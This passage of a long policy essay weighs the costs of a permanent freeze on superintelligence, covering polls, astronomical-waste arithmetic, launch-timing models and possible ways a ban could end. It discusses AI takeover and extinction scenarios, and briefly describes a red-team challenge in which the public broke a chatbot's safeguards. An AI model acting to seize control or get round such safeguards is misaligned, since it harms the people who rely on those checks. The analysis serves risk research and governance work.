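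Retired people still live among others who need things from them, so the comparison doesn't extend to deep redundancy. A freeze would preserve much of that need, but partly by preserving the problems that make effort necessary. An oncologist may find great meaning in her work, but she would hardly want people to keep getting cancer so that she could continue it. Loss of purpose is a good reason to preserve some activities for people and to move slowly enough for them to adapt, but a much weaker reason to refuse treatments to those who are dying now.

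### What the public wants

If consent matters, so does public opinion. Most polls on superintelligence find that people want strict limits, though campaign groups commissioned several of them.

| Survey | Who took part | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted fast development with little regulation |
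| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | More than 2,000 British adults | A law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |

The first two organisations campaign for restrictions, and people often agree with a proposal when nobody mentions what they would give up. Pew doesn't campaign for restrictions and also found far more concern than excitement, but it asked about AI in daily life, not about a ban. Both countries are rich, so these surveys also reveal little about the worldwide majority whose consent Häggström wants.

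None of the three surveys included Bostrom's trade, in which people accept a risk of extinction for a chance of a much longer life. An older survey suggests that many would not want the longer life. In 2013 Pew asked 2,012 American adults whether they would choose medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond. Thirty-eight per cent said they would and 56 per cent said they would not, although about two-thirds thought that most other people would. Some may have imagined decades of frailty, whereas Bostrom assumes the extra years would be free of it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People near death may value extra years more than healthy people expect.

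The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 per cent also combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who want to wait until it is safe. This makes little difference for a pause, because both groups support it at the start. If decades pass without a solution, those who wanted to wait will be much older when they have to decide whether to accept some risk after all.

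## What a permanent freeze would cost the long-term future

The calculations so far have counted only people alive today. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, including people whose existence depends on what we choose. They could outnumber everyone now alive so heavily that the main question about a freeze becomes how many of them would live and how good their lives would be.

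### Why delay costs little and permanence costs nearly everything

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also live as simulated minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

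Bostrom argues that total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if a settled future lasted only one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles space. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

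If people can't settle space without superintelligence, a permanent freeze gives up that whole future, while a delay gives up only a small fraction of it. A wiki entry also called *Astronomical waste* distinguishes what is lost when expansion is delayed from what is lost when it fails, and notes that people who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the latter. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument should be willing to wait a very long time for a safe way to build superintelligence, but should regard never building it as almost as bad as extinction.

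For any delay that people might realistically choose, the stars left unused during it hardly matter. Fifty years is one twenty-millionth of a billion years. The main danger in waiting that long is that something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime.

### Would a freeze be an existential catastrophe?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation" as a kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature. One version is a plateau, where progress levels off far below maturity. A freeze at the late-2026 level would fit that description if only superintelligence could take people much further, but not if human researchers with permitted AI could get most of the way to maturity in a few thousand years.

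In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. One of his examples of such a dystopia is a world that renounces all further technological progress and so remains exposed to natural disasters. A freeze on AI would rule out much less, since people could still develop vaccines or learn to deflect asteroids. But the potential in Ord's definition also includes whatever people might have become, since Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that he does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.

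A freeze meets Ord's definition of existential catastrophe only if it is irreversible and forfeits most of what was possible. No freeze is literally irreversible, because a later government could always repeal it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example that shows why the literal reading is too strict. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it before humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, but the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe.

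Greaves therefore suggests defining an existential catastrophe as an event that eliminates a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. She would count 90 per cent, or even 50, as a large fraction. On this definition, a freeze that had a good chance of ending safely within a few centuries would not be a catastrophe when governments adopted it, even if it turned out to last forever.

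Whether a freeze gives up most of what was possible depends on what was possible without it. If every superintelligence would kill everyone, a freeze loses nothing, because the great future was never available. Discovering this would be terrible news, but Greaves distinguishes events that cause a loss from events that reveal one. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. The catastrophe happens when it takes power, though its subjects learn of it only later.

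She also discusses "existential eucatastrophes", events as good as existential catastrophes are bad, and mentions friendly advanced AI as a possible example. If safe superintelligence was always unlikely, building it would be a eucatastrophe, but never building it would be close to what people should have expected. A freeze is most clearly a catastrophe if humanity had a good chance of building superintelligence safely and the freeze nearly eliminated that chance.

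Many freezes would fall between these cases, and the label is then little help in deciding what to do. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, reducing existential risk should be the only priority for people who care about the long term. A frozen civilisation that lasted for ages and treated its members well might be somewhere in between.

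### How long a frozen civilisation would last

Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. If it stays at *m*, the chance that civilisation survives *t* years is

(1 − *m*)ᵗ,

and the expected span is 1/*m* years. At Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000, with an expected span of about 1,000 years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about one in 22,000. For comparison, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

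The result changes completely if people can reduce the risk.

| Background risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 100,000 years | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 37% | Almost none | None |
| 0.01% a year, constant | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | None |
| 0.1% at first, then a thousandth lower each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1% at first, then a hundredth lower each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |

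Any constant risk, however small, eventually destroys civilisation. A risk that keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion may never do so, because the yearly risks add up to a finite total, which is about 10 per cent in the last row. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord making the same point. Humanity has to make this century's risk very low and then keep reducing it, but it doesn't have to eliminate the risk.

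Superintelligence might be the quickest way to reduce existential risk, but it may not be the only one. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century. If that were the only risk, humanity could expect to last about a million years. Apart from AI, most of the remaining risk comes from human technology, and Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 this century. People could reduce that risk with better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and controls on dangerous research, none of which obviously requires superintelligence.

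The risk could also rise. Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe may grow as AI gives more people the necessary skills, and a freeze at the late-2026 level would leave people using models that already have some of those skills. If background risk doubled to 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall from 37 to 14 per cent. A freeze that depended on tyranny would add another danger.

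Building superintelligence wouldn't necessarily eliminate background risk either. Carlsmith expects that it could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but would not be surprised if the years just after its safe creation were still dangerous. The benefit of building it is therefore only the amount by which it reduces background risk.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

In Binder's 2021 model, humanity succeeds if it survives until the launch of superintelligence and the launch then goes well. If *p* is the risk from launching now, waiting improves the chance of success as long as

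(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) > *m*.

The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch, and the right side is the chance that something else destroys humanity during the year.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by about a tenth each year, as in the earlier example, waiting the first year brings a relative gain of 2.5 per cent in the chance of success, far more than a background risk of 0.1 per cent. If the risk keeps falling at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is when it reaches *m*/(*m* + *r*), which here is about 1 per cent and takes thirty years to reach. Humanity has about a 3 per cent chance of destruction while it waits, but its overall chance of success rises from 80 to 96 per cent.

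For people alive today, the best delay in the same example was only eight months, because individuals die at a much higher rate than civilisations. Carlsmith compares a death rate of 0.75 per cent a year for individuals with his estimate of 0.1 per cent for civilisation. He concludes that more delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, even if safe superintelligence would remove all other risk. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

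Binder noticed that sharing safety research could backfire under this rule. A government that put its own chance of being destroyed at 1 per cent a year, perhaps because it feared nuclear war, would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9 per cent instead of waiting for it to fall to 1 per cent. A published technique that lowered the risk from 15 to 8 per cent might prompt that government to launch when humanity as a whole would be better off waiting.

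If research stops making progress, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero, and under the rule people should launch the system at once, however dangerous it is. A constant background risk will destroy humanity sooner or later, so any chance of a safe launch is better than none. This is a very strong argument against a permanent freeze, but it depends on the assumptions that people know progress has stopped and that the years before a launch have no value of their own.

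People are unlikely to know that progress has stopped for good. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is unsolvable, and that researchers have a 3 per cent chance of solving it in any year if it is solvable. Launching after a solution is safe, while launching without one carries a fixed risk *p*. Another year's wait is then worthwhile if

(chance of a solution that year) × *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*).

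The left-hand side is the expected reduction in AI risk. The right-hand side is the chance that another catastrophe happens first and prevents a launch that would have gone well. As failures accumulate, people become more confident that the problem is unsolvable, so the left-hand side shrinks. The table shows when they should stop waiting and launch if background risk is 0.1 per cent. Its last column assumes that a freeze slows research.

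| Risk of launching without a solution | 3% yearly chance of solving a solvable problem | 0.5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 73 years | Launch now |
| 50% | After 156 years | After about 550 years |
| 90% | After 229 years | After about 1,030 years |

Slower research can justify a longer wait because each year without a solution is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. It can also make waiting pointless, as in the top row, where the yearly chance of a solution is too small from the start to outweigh the background risk. The probabilities are invented, but the results show that someone who would eventually gamble on superintelligence may still have good reason to support a halt lasting several generations.

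### Building compared with freezing

The timing rule can never recommend a permanent freeze, because it gives no value to life under one. A fairer comparison is between

(1 − *p*) × V(build) and V(freeze),

where V(build) is the value of the future if superintelligence goes well and V(freeze) is the value of everything that happens under a freeze. If a failed launch leaves nothing of value, building is better when

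*p* < 1 − V(freeze)/V(build).

For a total utilitarian, these values depend mainly on how many good lives each future contains. The table assumes that people live for 100 years and that Earth, or each settled star, supports ten billion people at a time.

| Future | Total number of lives |
|---|---|
| Frozen civilisation on Earth, with an expected span of 1,000 years | 10¹¹ |
| Frozen civilisation on Earth that lasts a billion years | 10¹⁷ |
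| Settlement of the Virgo Supercluster for a billion years | 10³⁰ |

Even the billion-year freeze contains only one ten-trillionth as many lives as the settled supercluster. A total utilitarian who was certain that the only options were to freeze for ever or launch now should therefore launch, even at a 99.9999 per cent risk of extinction. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else. Some accept the conclusion, but many see it as a reason to doubt the view that leads to it.

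Even a total utilitarian can favour a freeze over launching now if the freeze might end well. Let *q* be the chance that people under a freeze eventually build superintelligence safely. V(freeze) is then at least *q* × V(build), so launching now is better only if its chance of success, 1 − *p*, is greater than *q* (ignoring the comparatively tiny value of life under the freeze). If launching now has a 10 per cent chance of success, a freeze with a 20 per cent chance of ending safely is twice as good. Total utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to keep a freeze reversible and to keep funding alignment research during it.

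### Could a frozen civilisation settle space?

The comparison changes again if people can settle other stars without superintelligence. Known physics appears to allow this, but no existing spacecraft comes close to being able to do it. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed a fusion-powered probe called Daedalus that would reach 12 per cent of the speed of light and pass a star six light-years away after about fifty years. The design had no crew and no way to stop, and nobody has yet built a fusion engine.

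Settling many stars would probably need a lot of automation. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a civilisation could reach millions of galaxies with probes that land, mine raw materials and build copies of themselves. These probes would have to work without human help for very long periods, which AI at the late-2026 level couldn't do. AI just below superintelligence might manage it. People might also develop the necessary machines slowly by ordinary engineering, but at a constant background risk of 0.1 per cent, civilisation might not last long enough.

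Settling other star systems would also make the freeze much harder to maintain. A report from a colony four light-years away takes four years to arrive, and a ship sent to stop a forbidden project would take decades. The colonists could build a superintelligence before anyone on Earth could respond, and it might later come to Earth. A government determined to keep AI capability capped forever would therefore have a reason to forbid distant colonies. The freeze could then keep humanity from settling other star systems, even though people could reach them without superintelligence.

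Distant colonies would also protect civilisation against disasters on Earth, so a ban on them would make a frozen civilisation less secure. Settlements within the solar system, where messages take hours at most, would be easier to inspect and would give some of the same protection. They could support many more people than Earth alone, but only a tiny fraction of the number in Bostrom's estimate.

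It may also be impossible to settle the stars, with or without superintelligence, in which case V(build) would be much smaller. If a frozen civilisation could make itself secure enough to last as long as one with superintelligence, the two futures would contain similar numbers of people, and the comparison would depend on how good their lives were. If lives were twice as good after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 per cent.

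### When numbers matter less

A person-affecting view leaves nearly all later generations out of both V(build) and V(freeze). As Bostrom explains in a footnote, any policy with large effects on the future changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Someone born under a freeze in 2150 would probably not have existed without it. The people who would have lived among the stars never exist under a freeze, so on this view the loss of their future is not a loss to anybody. That leaves the choice facing people now alive, for whom Bostrom's simplest calculation allowed a risk of up to 97 per cent.

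Other people care about the future of humanity but not about its size. They want scientists, musicians and parents to exist in a thousand years, and think ten billion people are enough. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value now, such as research or a tradition they belong to, depends on others carrying it on after them. A frozen civilisation could carry these things on. If it had 80 per cent of the value of a successful launch, building would be worthwhile only at a risk below 20 per cent.

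This gives a better case for a permanent freeze than any view that simply adds up lives, but it works only if the civilisation lasts. A thousand years is a small part of the time humanity could have on Earth alone. Anyone who supports a freeze for this reason should therefore care as much about pandemics and nuclear war as about AI.

Such a view also has to answer the objection that more good lives make the future better. Suppose a frozen Earth could support a second, equally happy population on Mars without making anyone worse off. Many people would consider this an improvement, though perhaps not one worth risking extinction for. The view can accept this by holding that each additional world adds value, but less than the one before, as it would if part of the future's value comes from its variety.

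### Suffering, and whether success would be good

Some people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. Greaves observes that such views are less likely to imply that early human extinction would be bad, and she cites work on the question by Johan Gustafsson and Andreas Mogensen. On these views, the happy lives that a freeze would prevent matter little. The important comparison is between the suffering under a freeze and the suffering after a launch, whether or not the launch succeeded.

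A freeze would leave a lot of suffering in place. People would still get painful diseases, and farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many after lives in severe confinement. A successful superintelligence might end both. But a civilisation that spread to other stars could also take its cruelties with it, or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffered. A freeze that kept people on Earth would limit the possible scale of such suffering.

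Suppose a freeze would involve 100 units of suffering and a successful launch 10. If a failed launch killed everyone and created no new suffering, launching would involve less suffering at any level of risk, and failure would involve the least of all. Now suppose instead that one failure in a hundred creates 100,000 units. At a 50 per cent risk of failure, the expected suffering from launching is

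0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 505 units,

about five times as much as under the freeze. Unlikely but enormous outcomes therefore dominate this calculation, just as they do for a total utilitarian.

People disagree about how likely such failures are. An AI with no interest in humans would have little reason to keep them alive and miserable. For that to happen, developers might have to partly succeed at alignment, so that the AI cares whether people exist but not about their welfare. That outcome may be unlikely, but an AI could also create suffering without caring about humans, for example by running simulations of animals or training other AI systems that can feel pain. People who give priority to preventing suffering can also think it wrong to kill people to prevent it, so they need not favor a reckless launch even when it would be expected to reduce total suffering.

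Someone with more conventional values may still doubt that success would be very good. An aligned AI does what people intend, and those people may be selfish or sincerely wrong about what makes life worth living. If a successful launch would achieve only a tenth of its possible value, V(build) is ten times smaller. That hardly matters to a total utilitarian comparing it with a frozen Earth. But if a freeze is worth 5 per cent of the best possible future, this reduction lowers the highest acceptable risk from 95 to 50 per cent.

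An AI takeover could also be less bad than it sounds. Greaves points out that if intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans and had good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Those beings could be AI systems, or AI that felt nothing could create large numbers of other beings who lived well. If a takeover had some chance of ending that way, a higher risk of takeover would be acceptable. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is sentient, let alone whether one that had seized control would be happy.

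### Barnett's objections to *Astronomical Waste*

Barnett, who opposed long delays, argued that Bostrom's case for safety over speed relies on four assumptions, none of which he found overwhelmingly compelling. But some of those assumptions also support the claim that a permanent freeze would be a catastrophe, so rejecting them weakens that claim too.

The argument assumes that value increases in proportion to resources, so that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one. Bostrom noted that his conclusion survives if only one significant component of value increases in that way, even if others, such as diversity, grow more slowly. That doesn't answer someone who thinks additional galaxies add less and less of everything that matters, and who therefore has less reason to mind a permanent freeze. If each tenfold increase in the number of lives added the same value, counting from a single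 life, a frozen Earth with 10¹¹ lives would be worth 11/30 of a settled supercluster with 10³⁰. The highest acceptable risk for avoiding the freeze would then fall from almost 100 per cent to about 63 per cent.

Barnett also objected that the argument treats existing people as replaceable, because it implies that nothing would be lost if everyone alive died painlessly and an equally good civilisation immediately took over. Bostrom could reply that his result holds even if people now alive count for more than future people. If each of today's eight billion people counted as much as a billion future people, together they would still count for fewer than 10¹⁹ future lives, compared with 10³⁰. But the objection may be that no number of possible people can justify sacrificing actual ones, in which case larger numbers don't answer it. This version of the objection supports looking for a cure for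 ageing now, and also counts against a launch that might kill eight billion people for the sake of those who could come later.

His third objection is that a long delay might change what people value. If human values are fragile enough that AI could easily get them wrong, they could also change beyond recognition over a million years of cultural and biological evolution. The civilisation that settled space might then be worth much less by present standards. This objection is strong against a delay of a million years but weak against one of fifty. Values would also keep changing after a launch, perhaps much faster. Some changes might be improvements, as the abolition of slavery was, and people who wanted time to think before making irreversible choices would count these as a benefit of waiting.

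The last assumption is that people should not discount the future. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but even a small rate can overturn his conclusion. At 1 per cent a year, the 10³⁰ lives in the settled supercluster would together count for less than one life today if they began 10,000 years from now. The usual reply is that a person's suffering is no less bad because it happens later. It is reasonable to give less weight to a future that may never arrive, but background risk already accounts for that, so discounting for it would count it twice.

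Discounting the future gives people less reason to wait for a safer launch, and much less reason to think that never launching would be a catastrophe. Binder's rule adds the discount rate to the background risk, so at a rate of 1 per cent humanity would launch after seven years, when the AI risk had fallen to about 10 per cent, instead of after thirty years, when it had fallen to 1 per cent. The same rate also removes most of the value of the distant future, which is the main loss from a permanent freeze.

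## How a freeze could end

Most people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence want the ban to end one day. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting their treaty might be justified if alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years, experts agreed that the methods work on superintelligence, misuse was strongly controlled, and there was a single cautious AI project under international monitoring. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that keeping humanity at its present level for ever would be "a poor choice" even if it didn't require tyranny. However, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Aguirre thinks people should never develop AI above certain levels.

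The treaty drafts explain how to stop AI development in far more detail than how to restart it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the book's website, deliberately omits a shared plan for later AI development, because governments can agree to stop without agreeing on what comes next. This makes the treaty easier to sign but leaves the hardest decision to governments that may no longer trust each other. A commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong post about the MIRI treaty, didn't think this was a serious flaw, because the treaty creates a body that can change the rules. That body would still need a way to tell when it was safe to change them.

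### Smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares propose raising human intelligence through biotechnology because they think scientists now rely too heavily on trial and error, which won't work if the first mistake with superintelligence is fatal. The people they have in mind would judge their own plans so well that they would expect an engineering project to finish on time only if it would.

Genetics offers much less than this so far. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly, and researchers combine them into a score that partly predicts a person's IQ. Parents using IVF could choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is roughly

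15 × *k* × √(*R*²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and *k* is 1.54 for a choice among ten embryos. The formula includes the 2 because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. Choosing an embryo using a score that explained 10 per cent of the variation would gain about 5 IQ points. A perfect score, which would explain perhaps half the variation, would gain about 11.5. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the scores then available would gain about 2.5.

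If everyone gained even 11.5 IQ points, about nine times as many people would score above 145. But Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers more capable than any who have ever lived. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that ten rounds of selection might add somewhat under 130 points. Laboratories would have to grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells and repeat the process without any births in between. Japanese researchers have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but nobody has done it in humans. The estimate also extrapolates a pattern found among ordinary people to people far more intelligent than anyone who has existed.

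If the technique took 15 years to develop, the enhanced children took 25 years to grow up and become researchers, and they then worked on alignment for 20 years, the freeze would have to last 60 years. By then, even slow progress in training methods could have made it possible to do forbidden training runs on a single chip. Enhancing adults would be much faster, but no known treatment raises adult intelligence by nearly this much.

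Enhanced people might also fail, since great intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Carlsmith adds that some arguments for fearing AI also apply to enhanced humans, who might seek power and have different values from everyone else. He also expects that they would eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, which would bring back the problem of deciding which experiments are safe. People clever enough to solve alignment would probably also find cheaper ways to train AI, so the freeze would be hardest to enforce once they were adults.

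### Emulated brains

People might copy existing researchers instead of breeding better ones. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that produces behavior through the same internal processes as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would remember it or report that it couldn't.

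Researchers have mapped every connection in the brain of an adult fruit fly, but no method can yet record each signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Correcting errors accounts for most of the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. AI permitted under a freeze might do much of that proofreading.

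A map of a brain would not be enough to emulate it, because brains change as they learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that most emulations so far keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't form new memories. Nobody can yet watch individual connections change throughout a living brain for days. The memo argues that emulation is a poor investment because advanced AI will probably arrive first. That objection would not apply under a freeze, which would give researchers decades to work on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work on it directly.

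A ban on advanced AI might accidentally cover emulations. The draft treaty on the book's website defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, and training as any process that adjusts its parameters through learning. An emulation that learned from experience would fit both definitions. By the memo's rough estimate, it would perform between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations after 12 to 39 days of ordinary thinking. It would also need at least 10,000 H100s, far more than anyone could run without inspectors.

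Governments could exempt brain emulations from the freeze. An emulation of a trustworthy person should share that person's motives, which is its great advantage over an artificial network. But its owner could edit it, copy it thousands of times, or run it on better hardware faster than any human can think. A small error in how it learns might slowly change its character. It might also be able to suffer, and its owner could switch it off or force it to work. An exemption would therefore need limits on copying, speed and modification, and some legal protection for the emulation.

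### AI with a proof of safety

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, relies on a world model, a specification and a verifier. If the verifier can't prove that the system meets the specification, it may still prove an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

The verifier is the most advanced part. In 2009 Australian researchers finished proving that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took about twenty person-years. Large neural networks are much harder to verify, so Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers extract the algorithm a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove things about that code. Researchers have extracted algorithms only from small networks doing simple tasks.

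Specifications are fairly easy to write for narrow jobs, such as keeping the voltage of a power grid within set limits, but very hard to write for a requirement like "do no serious harm". The world model is probably the part furthest from ready. A few equations describe two aircraft on a collision course well enough to verify a warning system, but for an AI that gives advice, the model would have to predict what people do with the advice and what happens next.

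The proof is of limited value because the world model could be wrong. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of catastrophe is at most *ε* if the model is right, and there is a chance *δ* that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total risk could then be as high as about *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 5 per cent, the total could be about 5 per cent, almost all of it from possible errors in the model, which the proof does not reduce.

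Developers will probably learn to guarantee safety one application at a time, starting with narrow systems that most freezes would permit anyway. Finke suggests that governments could relax the limits once developers can build systems with such guarantees that deliver a large share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. By then, people might have little reason to want unrestricted AI.

### Approval in stages

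The case-by-case approval Carlsmith describes would end a freeze gradually. For each step, developers would submit a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the step is safe enough, to a regulator that builds no AI, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Carlsmith thinks this could work within one country but sees a serious difficulty between rival countries. A safety case for an American system would reveal American methods, and Chinese inspectors might pass them to a secret project, so each approval could make the ban easier to break.

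He wants the standard for approval to account for the drawbacks of further delay, including progress by projects that evade the ban. Suppose the next step carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and another year of research would lower it to 9 per cent. Waiting would raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, a relative gain of 1.1 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of some other catastrophe during the year is 0.1 per cent, even if illegal AI projects add another 0.5 per cent. If they add 2 per cent, the regulator should approve the step now, although the step itself is no safer.

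A standard like this gives developers a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are. During the 1960 presidential campaign, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was well ahead. Regulators would therefore need their own intelligence about secret projects, and the public might find it hard to check the regulators' reasoning.

The open letter of October 2025, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, instead set a fixed standard for ending the prohibition, which was scientific consensus and public support. Companies can't avoid meeting that standard by pointing to a rival. But somebody has to decide which scientists count and how many may dissent, and a determined minority could block a consensus for decades. Carlsmith's objection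 to very high fixed standards applies here too.

Governments could also appoint experts to judge whether developers have met particular technical goals. Finke gives an example of how such goals can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected chatbot give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the private test had been the condition for ending a freeze, the freeze would have ended before the public challenge showed that the safeguard could be broken.

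### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a pause with a different purpose. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. Ordinary life and most research would continue. MacAskill has suggested it might last a million years.

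Under the proposal, ending a freeze would also require people to reflect on what to ask a superintelligence for, which alignment research can't settle. People might not know what to ask for even if they knew exactly how to make a superintelligence obey them. If alignment stays unsolved, though, the reflection would add little delay, since people would be waiting anyway.

The main weakness of a long reflection is that it might never end. Philosophers have debated the good life for more than two thousand years without converging, and nobody has proposed a clear test of when the reflection would be complete. The economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea in 2021, partly because preventing irreversible choices everywhere would take a very powerful world authority. The officials running that authority would have a personal interest in concluding that people needed more time to reflect. To have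 even odds of surviving a million-year reflection, humanity would also have to keep the yearly risk of extinction below one in 1.4 million.

Fixing the length of the freeze at, say, a century would avoid some of these problems. People would have time to argue through the main options and would know when they had to decide. But every faction would also have a deadline for seizing control of the decision.

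### Endings nobody planned

A freeze might collapse before it could end in any of these ways. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with 1 per cent of the leading developer's compute would catch up with a halted leader in about four and a half years. If the compute needed falls more slowly, by a factor of 1.3 a year, catching up would take about eighteen years.

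Large secret projects are possible even under a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is better evidence about unverified bans than about the verified kind Scher and colleagues propose. They warn that suspicion alone could end a freeze, because leaders who feared a secret project was close to success might cancel the ban and race to build superintelligence themselves.

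A country could also leave openly. Finke recommends four months' notice instead of the year in MIRI's draft, because the fastest builder of a large AI data centre needed about four months, and members might have to respond to an outsider that was catching up. A short notice period helps members keep their lead over outsiders but leaves them less time to stop a member that intends to break out. The website draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

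The governments that enforce the ban might collapse. The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, which left strategic weapons in four new countries. The treaty survived because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join it and gave up the weapons by the end of 1996. Moving warheads takes months and is hard to hide, whereas anyone who took over an abandoned data centre could start training at once. A catastrophe that destroyed chip factories and power stations would threaten the ban less, since few people could build advanced AI afterwards.

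Governments could also lose the will to enforce the freeze. If the ban works, each year without a disaster makes the inspectors look more like a waste of money. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. No country has ever formally left that treaty, so membership can outlast any serious effort to enforce it.

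These dangers add up over time. If secret development, withdrawal, collapse and neglect each had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending the freeze in any year, the freeze would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. People who reject every planned exit as too risky should compare that risk with the risk of these endings, in which the most reckless developers might be the ones who build superintelligence.

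### Firm but reversible

A ban that is easy to lift can also easily end while it is still needed. Finke surveyed the exit terms of major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. Most cover only how long the treaty lasts and how a country may leave. The table shows what happened to five of them.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Outcome |
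|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
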